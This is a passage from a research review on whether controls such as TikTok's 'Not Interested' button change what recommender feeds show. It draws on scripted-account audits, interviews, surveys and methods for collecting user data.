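### Feeling in control and being shown something different

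The three main studies of controls cover different parts of the question.

| Study | What people could change | How much control they felt | What they were shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (design only) | Use of their data and the share of AI recommendations | No results reported | The same twelve headlines for everyone |
| Carroll and colleagues | Film recommendations, by typed request | 5.4 out of 7, against 4.4 with filters only | Fewer films they had already seen |
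| Guo and colleagues | Their list of interests on Instagram | Not reported | A match on the same day for 79.6% of new interests |

Wu and colleagues' design could make people feel more in control without changing anything they see, and the placebo controls that König mentions did make users more satisfied. People's reports of feeling in control are therefore poor evidence that a control works, and a company could improve those reports with just a well-designed settings page. Carroll and colleagues measured both feelings and recommendations and found that both improved, but their study was small and did not measure how well the recommended films matched people's requests. Tests with scripted accounts can check whether the buttons that platforms already offer do anything.

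People's use of controls is not much better evidence. In a trial of a system with user-controlled settings, *Beyond Centralization* (2026) recorded 248 settings changes over 53 days and an average satisfaction of 3.93 out of 5. Participants could choose between standard recommendations and a more diverse mix, and they clicked more often on the standard ones. The paper concludes that people prefer personalization by default but value being able to choose diversity. The clicks support the claim about personalization only if people click on what they want to see more of.

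In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) gave ten people three sets of controls over a Bluesky feed, each set including the previous one. Participants used broad settings to steer the feed, actions on single posts to refine it, and filters to remove things. More controls did not necessarily feel like more work. Participants' experience depended more on whether they could check what a control had done and repair the result.

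Users can't easily verify that a control works, even when it does. The Instagram figures imply that about 46% of new interests would have received a matching video on the same day without any of the special measures, although the two measurements are defined slightly differently. More than half of the matches would therefore have arrived anyway. A woman who adds painting to her list and sees a painting video that evening will naturally credit her request, but she can't tell from her own feed whether she is right. Guo and colleagues could estimate the difference only because they compared large groups of users.

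## Tests of live platforms with scripted accounts

Guo and colleagues gave different users different versions of Instagram. Researchers outside a platform can't do that, but they can run scripted accounts. Because a program controls everything these accounts do, the researchers know what the platform is reacting to. These tests leave out people's beliefs and vary only the signals the platform receives, whereas Cen and colleagues kept the songs random and varied what listeners believed.

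To test what pressing "Not Interested" on cooking videos does, researchers need two accounts with the same history running at the same time, one that presses the button on every cooking video and one that scrolls past. With only one account, they couldn't tell the button's effect from a change that affected everyone, such as cooking videos becoming rarer that week. The two feeds would differ a little even without the button, because feeds are partly random. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) measured this noise by running pairs of new accounts that behaved identically and counting the videos that only one of the two received. A signal such as "Not Interested" has a detectable effect only if it makes two feeds differ by more than this noise.

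### YouTube's buttons in 2022

The first large test of such buttons used real people. In 2022 Ricks and McCrosky, working for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave volunteers a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video YouTube recommended. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) explain in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* that each click made the extension press one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, chosen at random for each volunteer. Later recommendations resembled the rejected videos least when that button was "Don't recommend channel". A Popular Science article, *You can now tell Facebook to show less posts you hate*, reported that the study covered nearly 23,000 people and almost 568 million recommended videos, and that people's choices did very little to change what YouTube recommended next.

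Liu and colleagues ran their own test with scripted accounts in August 2022. Each account first watched 40 videos, for up to 30 minutes each, from channels on one of four topics: the alt-right, anti-theism, the American political left or the American political right. It then repeatedly used one method to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. Some accounts watched neutral news, and some disliked or deleted videos they had already watched. Others pressed "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or the dislike button on recommended videos. A control group only reloaded the homepage.

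"Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. None of the methods significantly reduced the topic's recommendations in the list beside a playing video, but watching videos on the topic had barely affected that list, so there was little to remove.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether YouTube's buttons work, but they tested different uses of them. Mozilla's volunteers clicked on whatever annoyed them and otherwise used YouTube as usual, which may have included watching videos much like the ones they had rejected. Liu and colleagues' accounts pressed the button whenever the homepage offered a video from the topic's channels, and did nothing else. The scripted test therefore shows what the button can do for someone who always rejects unwanted videos and never watches them, while Mozilla's is closer to what it does for ordinary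 users. The most effective button may also have differed between the studies because blocking a channel removes only one creator's videos, and a political topic has many creators.

The "Not interested" button also can't help people who don't know about it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults, and 44% had not known it existed.

### Copied accounts on TikTok

The most careful test of a refusal button so far is on TikTok. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, wanted to compare accounts with identical histories, which is hard because no two feeds are the same. They recorded what one account had watched and skipped, then sent TikTok that record on behalf of several new accounts. To check that this worked, they compared four copies of an account that had watched cooking videos with the original and with three blank accounts. The copies received about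 as many cooking videos as the original, and considerably more than the blank accounts.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried not to change the feed by measuring it. They avoided the share menu because TikTok might treat opening it as a sign of interest. By contrast, *AutoLike*, a tool for automated tests of TikTok's app, identifies each video by simulating someone who is about to share it (*AutoLike*, 2025).

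The study covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. The researchers considered cooking fairly innocuous and the other two potentially harmful to some viewers. They ran the experiment five times for each topic, and each run had three phases of 200 videos.

In the first phase, an account searched for the topic and watched the first 25 results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in its main feed, watching every video on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of this account's feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. Betting videos also reached 44.5% and fitness videos 38%, compared with 1.5% each for accounts that skipped everything. The cooking figures are probably a little low, because the language model that classified the videos by their descriptions and hashtags missed about a fifth of the cooking videos in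 a check against human judges.

Kaplan and colleagues then tested the effect of refusing recommendations, using only cooking videos. They made six copies of an account that had been watching cooking videos. Two copies went on watching them, two skipped them, and two pressed "Not Interested" on each one. Over the next 200 videos per account, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. The last share was not significantly different from that of an account that had never shown interest in cooking. The accounts that kept watching saw less cooking than in the first phase, when the share was 44.5%, perhaps because the copies did not inherit the 25 videos from the search.

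These figures understate how well the button worked. The accounts that used it watched each cooking video first, so they gave TikTok a positive implicit signal and a negative explicit one about the same video. TikTok clearly gave more weight to the explicit signal, as people would hope, since someone who watches a video and then rejects it has usually made up her mind.

The result was less consistent across all fifteen runs. Both skipping videos and pressing the button reduced the topic's presence in the feed over time, and the button worked significantly better than skipping in ten runs: three of five for cooking, three of five for fitness and four of five for betting. In the other five, skipping worked about as well. Skipping also takes less effort, because TikTok users have to press and hold on a video, or open the share menu, to find the button.

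### When an account goes back to watching

In the third phase, each of Kaplan and colleagues' runs had two accounts that had skipped the topic and two that had pressed "Not Interested". For another 200 videos, one account in each pair carried on as before, while the other went back to watching every video on the topic. The researchers called it a "relapse" if the account that went back received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

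| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

*Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, published in the researchers' own university's Northeastern Global News, reports that rejected topics may reappear within minutes once users stop pressing the button, so users may need to keep clicking. The experiment does not show this, because the accounts that stopped pressing also started watching videos on the rejected topic, and those were the only videos they watched to the end. This gave TikTok a strong new sign of interest, and in some runs it recommended the topic again. The article mentions the watching in its description of the third phase but not in its warning to users. The paper's abstract is also loose on this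 point, saying that the content came back once accounts ceased "to indicate disinterest".

The study could not show whether a refusal wears off by itself, because it had no account that stopped pressing the button and then skipped cooking videos like all the other accounts. Meta has said that refusals do wear off on Facebook. According to its *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), "Show less", since renamed "Not interested", lowers a post's ranking score only "temporarily".

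The table suggests that a past press of the button weighs more against later viewing than a past skip does, although with fifteen runs the gap between 11 and 5 is not conclusive. There are two possible reasons for the gap, and the experiment can't separate them. TikTok may keep a record of the press and give later viewing less weight because of it. Or the button may have left so few cooking videos in the feed that the account had little chance to show renewed interest. At the rates in the first cooking test, an account that had pressed the button would see about 10 cooking videos in the next 200, and one that had skipped would see 32. A shortage of videos could also explain why betting came back least often, since an account that has shown no interest in betting sees only about three betting videos in 200.

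Cooking videos may still have come back in some of the ten runs that showed no relapse after "Not Interested". The researchers' test allows a false alarm in only one comparison in a hundred, so if the account that kept pressing "Not Interested" saw 10 cooking videos in 200, the other account would have had to see about 25 for the difference to count as a relapse. The third phase also had no account that had watched cooking videos all along, so it is unclear how much of the original personalization a relapse restored.

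Whether TikTok was wrong to follow the new signal depends on the viewer. Our viewer might press "Not Interested" on dumplings because she is tired of them for now, then be glad to see them again a month later. Someone who has given up betting but watches a tipster's video late at night produces the same record of rejecting a topic and then returning to it. The word "relapse" fits only the second case.

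### Findings that go out of date

Platforms change their systems constantly, so the results of a test may no longer apply. In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated tests of TikTok, the oldest of which had been done more than three and a half years before. The work took about nine person-months, partly because the website had changed so much that the old programs no longer worked. An earlier study had found that following a creator affected the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos did, and that the effect grew when an account watched a video for longer or more than once.

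Some of that difference may come from the method. Mosnar and colleagues requested TikTok's records of their accounts under European data protection law, and the records indicated that the recommender may have ignored likes and follows in some of the tests. The follow button on TikTok's website did not seem to work even for ordinary accounts. When an action has no effect in a test, the cause may therefore be a broken button or a platform that disregards accounts it suspects of being automated. The results also changed when the researchers used a different measure of personalization or a slightly different topic.

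Kaplan and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing the mobile app, which accounts for about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic. They still describe their results as a picture of the algorithm at a single point in time. Watching brought the most cooking videos, skipping brought fewer, and using the button brought the fewest. That order is more likely to last than the exact percentages.

### Controls that take instructions

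When someone presses "Not Interested" on a dumpling video, the platform has to work out whether she objected to, for example, the dumplings, the cook or the music. Since mid-2025, TikTok and Meta have added controls that let people name a topic. The table is based on TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025), Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) and Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). For Facebook, it uses Meta's announcement as quoted in Sunil's *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (2026).

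| Control | What a person can ask for | What the company says it does |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, Manage Topics (June 2025) | More or less of over ten broad topics, such as sports or travel | Changes how often a topic appears, but never removes it entirely |
| TikTok, Smart Keyword Filters (June 2025) | No videos containing a chosen word | Limits videos with that word and, using AI, with similar words |
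| Instagram, Your Algorithm (short videos from December 2025, whole app from June 2026) | More or less of any topic the person types | Changes recommendations across the app |
| Threads, Dear Algo (February 2026) | More or less of a topic, in a public post | Changes the feed for three days |
| Facebook, Your Algorithm (October 2026) | More or less of anything, in the person's own words | Changes recommendations within the same session |

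On Instagram, some recommended posts now carry a label such as "From Running" that links them to an interest on the viewer's list. The viewer can see which interest led to the recommendation and change it, so she has to guess less than someone who has only a "Not Interested" button.

Facebook may also now ask people who press "Interested" or "Not interested" what they liked or disliked about the post, according to Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026). The answer could show whether someone disliked the dumplings or the music. The new tools are in the three-dot menu on every post, which makes them easier to find than a button hidden behind a long press.

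Dear Algo is the most unusual of these controls because its requests are public, and other people can repost a request to apply it to their own feeds. Anyone who uses it to see less about an illness, for example, has to make that request publicly.

Most of these instructions supplement rather than replace what the system infers from behaviour. TikTok says that its topic settings influence how often a topic appears "as your interests evolve over time". Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, told Technology Magazine, in *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, that when people engage with many of the posts they requested, their engagement should "teach the main algo" to keep showing them. A woman who asks for basketball during a final and opens every post could still get basketball posts after the three days are over. On Facebook, Meta combines what people write with its existing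 signals, according to Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*. In the Instagram system that Guo and colleagues described, however, people's edits take precedence.

### Which should prevail

Trattner, who studies news recommenders, asks what should happen when a user's instruction conflicts with what the user does next. In his example, someone spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both move on, but the feed may keep showing articles about the illness. If the person removes the topic and later opens one article about it, a system that weighs both signals might start to treat the topic as an interest again.

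Trattner argues that a removal or pause should last for a stated time unless the person deliberately changes it, and that reading one related article should not end it. Milder requests, such as "show less", could keep adapting to behaviour as long as the platform makes that clear. He also wants people to be able to suspend a single inferred interest without losing the useful ones, and to know what the platform will recommend instead.

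People change their minds and forget their settings, so a platform that keeps following old removals will sometimes get it wrong. Someone who removed dumplings in March and spends October searching for dumpling recipes probably wants them back. But she can still search for dumplings, and she can edit her list if the app shows it to her. Dropping a removal too soon can do more harm, because someone who is trying to stop betting then gets betting videos when he is least able to resist them. This favours Trattner's rule for removals, particularly on risky topics. An end date also deals with most of the forgetting.

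A platform could ask users instead of guessing, much as Facebook now does after they press "Not interested". When our viewer starts watching dumpling videos again, the app could ask whether she wants the topic back. The same question would itself tempt the man who has given up betting, so for some topics the platform should leave the removal in place without asking.

By Trattner's standard, TikTok's "Not Interested" button is ambiguous because its label doesn't specify whether it applies to the video or the topic, or for how long. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of Kaplan's co-authors, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as promised is a "dark pattern", or deceptive design, and breaks the European Union's Digital Services Act. That is a strong conclusion to draw from this experiment, because in the first cooking test the button cut cooking videos by 84%, and the relapses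 came after the accounts had gone back to watching. His case would be stronger if TikTok promised lasting removal.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how people can influence them. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend feedback with "swift, direct and lasting effects". Trattner proposes testing controls over time, to see whether a removed topic returns before the agreed date and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. Copied accounts would provide the baseline. One copy could remove betting from its list of topics while another kept it, and a month later both could watch the same few betting videos.

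### What the scripts leave out

A scripted account has no tastes, so it can't show why people skip videos or how many of them press buttons. It shows how TikTok responds to an account that refuses consistently across 200 videos. Very few people are that consistent, so the tests probably overstate what the button does for a typical user.

The tests may also understate how much users can change their recommendations. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts rejected one topic without taking up another, but a person who is tired of dumplings usually starts watching something else, and often rejects dumpling videos at the same time. Liu and colleagues cite two earlier tests in which accounts reduced conspiracy theories or one-sided politics in their YouTube recommendations by watching other kinds of videos.

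The scripted accounts had watched only a few hundred videos on a single interest, while a real user's account may hold years of cooking, football and news. These tests don't show whether pressing a button ten times would have as much effect on an account with five years of viewing history. Some researchers therefore make scripted accounts replay the histories of real people.

Kaplan and colleagues point out that their results do not contradict users who say the button failed them, because a measurable drop may be smaller than those users expected. At 4.75%, about ten in every 200 videos were still about cooking. Ten unwanted cooking videos are no hardship, but someone recovering from an eating disorder might find ten dieting videos an evening unbearable.

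These tests concern only an account's own feed. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts did not like, comment or follow, to avoid affecting other people. Their results are good evidence that, at least on TikTok, what a person does changes what that person sees next, but they cannot show how much it changes what anyone else sees.

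## Interviews and surveys on why people accept, ignore or resist

Interviews and surveys can reveal motives that logs and scripted accounts don't capture, but people's answers depend heavily on what they think the algorithm is doing.

### Folk theories

Platforms explain little about how they rank items, so people work out their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories. *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* (Smith, Jayne and Burke, 2022) gives the example of someone who believes that commenting on a video sends the algorithm a stronger signal than liking it. A folk theory may be true, and this one fits the simplified formula that Brown reproduces, but someone could apply it just as confidently to a platform where it is false.

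People often form these theories by trying things and watching how their feeds change. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, researchers interviewed 34 adults in Mandarin between December 2022 and April 2023. Twenty-nine used Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and 24 used Xiaohongshu, a sharing app known in English as RedNote. Many had noticed that searching for a subject brought more of it into their feeds. One woman found that certain tags made her own posts more visible, so she began searching by those tags to improve her recommendations. She also had to press "Not interested" several times to get rid of a kind of post. She thought the platform was testing her by cutting the posts slightly to see whether she noticed. But she would see the same thing if the system adjusted its estimates a little after each press.

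Trial and error is a poor guide to what changes a feed, because people have only one feed and nothing to compare it with. A man who had watched a couple of videos about OpenAI found his feed full of AI, stopped using the app for a while, and saw less AI content when he came back. The break may have caused the drop, but the interviews took place in the months after ChatGPT came out, when the amount of AI content was probably rising and falling in many people's feeds. To tell whether the break had worked, he would have needed a copy of his account that stayed in use while he was away. Kaplan and colleagues built copies of this kind for their tests.

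Some users' theories about how a recommender works are almost impossible to disprove. One participant thought the system had shown her posts about a hit film to see whether she was interested, and that they would disappear if she ignored them. But they would also disappear once the film stopped being popular, even if her theory was wrong.

Smith and colleagues describe how people who act on a false folk theory can become irritated when their efforts don't change their feeds, and how some turn to protest, as with the hashtag #RIPTwitter in 2016. Folk theories also made some LGBTQIA+ TikTok users cautious about which videos they finished, because they feared that watching the wrong one would make the platform label them incorrectly.

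### Reasons for ignoring a recommendation

*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* divides implicit signals by whether people mean to send them. Someone who watches a video to the end because she enjoys it sends a signal unintentionally. If she finishes it to get more videos like it, she sends the signal on purpose, which the researchers call "intentional implicit feedback". Explicit signals are a third category.

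Of the 34 participants, 21 had pressed "Not interested", 20 had deliberately ignored or swiped past posts to influence their feeds, 19 had searched for something new for the same reason, and 12 had stopped using a platform or switched to another. The table shows what people wanted to achieve by steering their feeds. The last two columns count each pairing of an action and a purpose once per person, so one person can appear several times.

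| Purpose | People who mentioned it | Uses of buttons and settings | Uses of ordinary behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More relevant recommendations | 23 | 14 | 18 |
| More variety | 18 | 5 | 24 |
| Less inappropriate content | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| Privacy | 2 | 2 | 0 |

People who wanted to remove something offensive used buttons, while people who were tired of seeing the same things usually searched for something else. Pressing "Not interested" rejects a post but gives the platform no information about what the person would rather see, so it is an indirect way to get more variety.

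Several people preferred swiping past a post to pressing the "Not interested" button, partly because swiping was faster. One woman kept the button for posts she "deeply detested", and another participant didn't want to mark posts that showed "facets of the real world", even if they were personally uninteresting. A third swiped past because she thought that if many people marked a post, it might not reach those who needed it.

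Her theory about the button was reasonable, since some people's negative feedback can affect what others see. But swiping past the video instead may not work as well as she hoped. Instagram also takes account of quick skips, and if Douyin does the same, each swipe she made to avoid judging the video for others still counts slightly against it.

People also complained that platforms gave too much weight to a single action. One participant searched for exam centres and received posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious even though she didn't believe in them. Another had moved on from the anime series *Haikyuu!!* and searched for a new one, but kept getting *Haikyuu!!* merchandise. *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search* (2025) describes similar frustrations in interviews with 14 current and former TikTok users, who had tried to get rid of unwanted content with varying success.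 Interviews with former users are valuable because people who leave a platform drop out of its records.

### Reasons for relying on recommendations

Three of the Chinese participants had turned personalization off because they worried about privacy or becoming addicted, but all three turned it back on. One man said he used Xiaohongshu much less with personalization off because the posts no longer appealed to him. He decided personalization saved him time, especially when he was looking for something specific.

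His reliance on recommendations is better evidence of a preference than the reliance of someone who has never tried the alternative. But he could choose only between a personalized feed and a dull one. His experience also shows why it is hard to curb overuse by turning personalization off. Doing so makes the app less appealing, which reduces use but also gives people a reason to turn personalization back on.

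For *Feeling Informed and Feeling Heard* (2026), Wan, Araujo and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 2,930 people in the Netherlands about their use of recommender systems on seven platforms. Frequent users of recommendations felt more competent in politics, apparently because they felt they saw more political information. They also felt the political system was more responsive to people like them, and this was associated with feeling that what they saw matched their opinions.

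The first result suggests a benefit, although people may misjudge how much political information they see. The second is harder to interpret. A woman whose feed agrees with her may conclude that politicians are listening, when the recommender has only matched the feed to her views.

### Three forms of resistance

A questionnaire published by Obreja, Rughiniș and Oprea in 2026 distinguishes three forms of resistance: avoidant, obfuscatory and counter-curative. *Platform-use motivations and bridging social capital in recommendation-driven social media* (Shi, Ma and Wang, 2026), which adapted part of the questionnaire for a survey, describes counter-curative resistance as deliberately steering recommendations through the platform's own features while still using the platform. Avoidance means keeping away from the algorithm's influence, and obfuscation means confusing it with misleading signals.

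The obfuscation example in the table is invented, and the others come from the Chinese interviews.

| Form | Example | What the platform records |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidant | A man stops using the app because his feed is full of AI videos | Days without any activity |
| Obfuscatory | A woman plays videos on random subjects so that the platform can't tell what interests her | Watch time that looks like real interest |
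| Counter-curative, using a button | A woman presses "Not interested" on posts she detests | A clear rejection of each post |
| Counter-curative, using behaviour | A man spends longer on snowboarding videos than on badminton videos because he wants to develop a new interest | Watch time that understates how much he likes badminton |

Only the button leaves a record that a platform can easily recognize as resistance. When the man avoids the app, his absence looks much like that of someone on holiday. It also affects the data as a whole, because if people who dislike their feeds leave, the platform learns mostly from people who are content to stay. Obfuscation, such as the woman's random viewing, adds false information. In a system that learns from everybody's behaviour, her viewing also becomes weak evidence about what people with similar histories might like.

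The last two rows belong to the same form but leave very different data, while the man's watch time looks much like the woman's random viewing. He wants the system to respond to his signal and she wants to make hers useless, but a log records only their viewing. A platform can't easily measure how common each form is from its own records, so researchers have to use questionnaires.

### What goes with resistance

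Yangyang Shi of Xiamen University led two surveys in late 2025 on who resists recommendations. Shi, Ma and Wang surveyed 459 Xiaohongshu users and measured counter-curative resistance with four statements, such as "I actively take steps to control or manage the platform's algorithmic recommendations". Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 565 users of various Chinese platforms for *Why Users Rebel Against Algorithms*, using a broader measure that included ignoring, questioning, avoiding and getting around recommendations.

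The table gives standardized coefficients (β). A β of 0.29 means people who score one standard deviation higher on the first measure score about 0.29 standard deviations higher on resistance, when the other factors in the model are held equal.

| Survey | Factor | β for resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 459 Xiaohongshu users | Using the app to find information | −0.14 |
| | Using it to interact with people | −0.27 |
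| | Using it for entertainment | +0.29 |
| 565 users of Chinese platforms | Seeing algorithms as fair | −0.47 |
| | Negative emotions about algorithms, such as irritation | +0.42 |

Shi and colleagues suggest that people who want to be entertained notice at once when a feed becomes repetitive, whereas people looking for information or company often find recommendations helpful. This would explain the result for entertainment, which may seem surprising because short-video feeds are designed to entertain. All the motives and background factors in their model together explained only 29% of the differences in resistance.

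In the larger survey, people who felt that algorithms control what they can see and do rated them as less fair (β = −0.36) and felt worse about them (+0.28). Feeling tracked and predicted was linked about as strongly to negative emotions (+0.27) but less strongly to lower fairness ratings (−0.13). If the relationship is causal, platforms can't prevent resistance just by predicting people's tastes more accurately, because some people dislike being predictable.

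But the two surveys questioned each person only once, so they cannot show what causes what. People may resist because they find a feed unfair, or they may come to see it as unfair after months of trying to change it. A bad feed could also cause both. The measures overlap too. Someone who thinks an algorithm is biased will almost automatically agree that she questions its recommendations, which could account for part of the −0.47. The broader measure includes ignoring recommendations, so it may count some people who just aren't interested.

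The problem of cause matters most for the finding that Xiaohongshu users who resisted more reported less "bridging social capital", meaning access to new people, ideas and information beyond their own circle (β = −0.52). Shi and colleagues suggest that managing one's recommendations might reduce chance encounters, though they warn against reading the result as an effect. In the interviews, 18 of the 34 participants had tried to change their feeds because they wanted more variety, so the influence could run the other way. People with monotonous feeds would report meeting few new ideas and would also have the most reason to resist. Researchers could separate the two explanations by questioning the same people several times, or by randomly giving some of them better controls and seeing whether their feeds broaden.

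### Who is able to resist

Resisting requires some awareness that an algorithm is at work. Ren and Jiang (2026), in *The impact of social media usage on algorithmic literacy among Chinese adults*, surveyed 951 people aged 18 to 45. People with more education and frequent social media users were more aware of algorithms, and people who were more aware did more to counteract filtering. Age made no difference. Yet among the 459 Xiaohongshu users, resistance had almost no correlation with education (−0.03) or frequency of use (−0.02), so education may help people understand a feed without making them want to change it.

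Knowing that behaviour affects recommendations may not be enough for users who want to change them. Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 young people in the UK aged 14 to 19 for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, using screenshots the participants had taken of their TikTok and Instagram feeds. Many had learned by trial and error how their behaviour affected recommendations. Some had also learned from school, from relatives who knew about technology or from making their own videos, while others relied mainly on friends. Most had ways of managing their feeds but found the process slow and unreliable, and their old behaviour continued to influence what they saw.

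One 19-year-old described looking at Instagram when she felt low, pausing on a few videos that matched her mood, and then being shown more and more of them. Her pauses acted as signals at a time when she was probably least able to control them, which makes it hard to expect young people to protect themselves by controlling their behaviour. Participants who left the platform instead missed out on conversations with their friends.

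Winstone and colleagues conclude that some people are better able to cope than others. The interviews support this for knowledge, but the researchers did not systematically record participants' mental health or social background, so the study can't show whether the most vulnerable had the fewest ways to cope.

The choice of app also matters. The Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* describes doctoral student Cameron Moy's comparison of YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook, the five platforms most popular with teenagers. Moy found nine common types of control, but the platforms differed widely in which they offered. Two teenagers who understand algorithms equally well can therefore differ considerably in how much they can resist, depending on which app their friends use. Moy also pointed out that any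 control over topics depends on how platforms label content, about which little is known.

Governments can change what platforms offer. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that from December 2026, American Instagram users aged 13 to 17 can choose a feed that shows only accounts they follow, in chronological order. Parents who supervise an account can make this the default, but the teenager can still open the recommended feed. Meta agreed to the change when it settled a lawsuit brought by US attorneys general. In Minnesota, according to Tech and Social Cohesion, a new law would require platforms to give people accessible ways to state their preferences and would limit algorithms that ignore those preferences.

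An opt-out helps those who want one, but the experience of the three Chinese adults suggests that some teenagers will soon switch back. A default set by a parent may last longer because it doesn't depend on the teenager's resolve. But it also makes resistance the parent's decision, which is hard to reconcile with treating young users as stakeholders in their own right.

In the Dutch survey, Wan and colleagues identified four groups: people who avoided recommender systems, and people who used them mainly for news, trends or brands. The groups differed in how much political information they felt they saw and in how politically competent they felt, even after the researchers controlled for the amount of platform use. But the researchers formed the groups from patterns of use, which don't reveal motives. An avoider may have rejected recommendations on principle or never taken an interest in them.

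### What people say they don't know

Complaints about a lack of information were much stronger in a public consultation that the European Commission held from June to September 2020, while preparing the Digital Services Act. The Commission asked whether people had enough information about why platforms recommended things to them. Ruohonen (2023), in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, counted 583 answers in which respondents found the information insufficient and only 58 in which they found it partly or fully sufficient.

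The ten-to-one ratio is weak evidence about Europeans in general, because people who answer a consultation on internet law tend to have strong opinions, and the 641 answers make up less than a quarter of the 2,863 valid responses. The explanations people gave are more useful. Many had looked for information and found it vague, misleading or hard to understand, and some said it wasn't available in their language. One called recommender systems "a complete blackbox for me". Others said they felt powerless, and some had tried to suppress the recommendations or wanted more information so that they could block them. Many companies, meanwhile, told the Commission that consumers were interested in personalization.

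The consultation is consistent with the Dutch survey, because a person can feel well informed by a feed and know almost nothing about why it shows her what it does. It doesn't describe the present situation, though, because some platforms, including Instagram and LinkedIn, now label posts with the reason for recommending them. Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 515 American adults for *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* because little was known about which of these labels people see and what they make of them.

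### Where people's accounts and the records differ

People's theories about the algorithm often match the direction of the effects found in tests. The Chinese participants thought that watching a video to the end sends a strong signal and that swiping past it sends a negative one, and the tests of TikTok support both beliefs. Their descriptions also fit the finding that a button works when someone uses it consistently. Earlier interviews that Liu and colleagues reviewed found that people generally considered platforms' controls ineffective and that removing unwanted content took sustained effort, the kind of effort the scripted accounts made.

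The findings conflict most clearly on how often people press the button. Most of the Chinese participants said they had used "Not interested", while *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* found that most people on one video service hardly ever reported a video. Both can be true, since someone who sees 200 videos a day and presses the button once a week uses it about once in 1,400 videos. She can honestly say that she uses it and that it does nothing, because a single press among so many other signals may have no visible effect.

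The participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* were active users who had agreed to talk about their feeds, so they probably tried to influence those feeds more than most people do. But interviews can miss attempts to steer recommendations, because people may adjust to an algorithm without noticing, as some listeners in the music-player experiment seem to have done.

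## Records of what real users saw and did

Unlike interviews and scripted accounts, records of real use show what a feed offered a person and how she responded, and researchers can pool thousands of these records. But each way of collecting them misses something, and people who share their records may differ from those who refuse.

### The Amsterdam plug-in

Bodo and colleagues called their tool Robin. They planned to recruit 1,600 people from the LISS panel, a publicly funded group of Dutch survey respondents that is representative in age, education and income. Participants would install a plug-in in their computer's browser, and the research company that runs the panel would look after them during the 24 months of data collection.

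The plug-in worked only on a fixed list of about 320 websites, including 117 news sites, 16 search engines and 6 social media sites. When a participant opened one of these, the plug-in sent the traffic through the project's server. The server decrypted and copied the data, filtered the copy and passed on the original. Traffic to other sites did not go through the server.

The copy included what the site could learn about the participant (for example, from cookies), what it showed her (news items, search results, advertisements, prices) and what she did there (such as commenting, sharing or searching further). Filters were meant to remove passwords, bank details and private messages before storage.

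The researchers would then link each person's record to her survey answers. The panel already held many of these answers from earlier studies, and the researchers could add new questions. A record might show that a participant saw ten articles about an election and opened two, but the researchers would have to test her knowledge to find out whether she learned anything from them. Bodo and colleagues did not think any single tool could record what people saw and opened and also measure what they learned.

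### Exposure and consumption in three kinds of record

Records of what users saw and did come from plug-ins like Robin, data donation, and the platforms' own logs. In data donation, people download their own history from a platform and give it to researchers. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) treats donation as a complement to other methods. Designers of donation systems have to weigh collecting as little data as possible against keeping enough to measure what a study is about.

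| Source | What it captures of exposure | What it captures of consumption | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | What loads on the chosen websites | Clicks, likes and viewing time in that browser | Most use of phone apps |
| Data donation | Whatever the platform puts in the export, such as every video that played | Viewing time, often only by inference, and some likes and shares | Items the platform left out or has since deleted |
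| Platform logs | Lists the system produced, which people may not have looked at | Every recorded click or view in that app | Other apps and websites, and people's reasons |

TikTok's data export doesn't record how long a user watched each video, so researchers who rely on donated exports have to infer it. For *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) collected histories from 100 users. Each entry gives a link and the video's start time. If one video started at 12:12:12 and the next at 12:12:24, the researchers inferred that the person watched the first for twelve seconds. This method can't show how long someone watched the last video before closing the app, and a video left playing for an hour looks the same as one watched for an hour. The researchers discarded any viewing longer than three times the video's length.

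TikTok's videos start automatically, so the viewing history mainly records what people were shown. People watched about half of the videos for less than 10% of their length, so a study that counted every entry as a choice to watch would be wrong about half the time.

### What people were shown and what they chose

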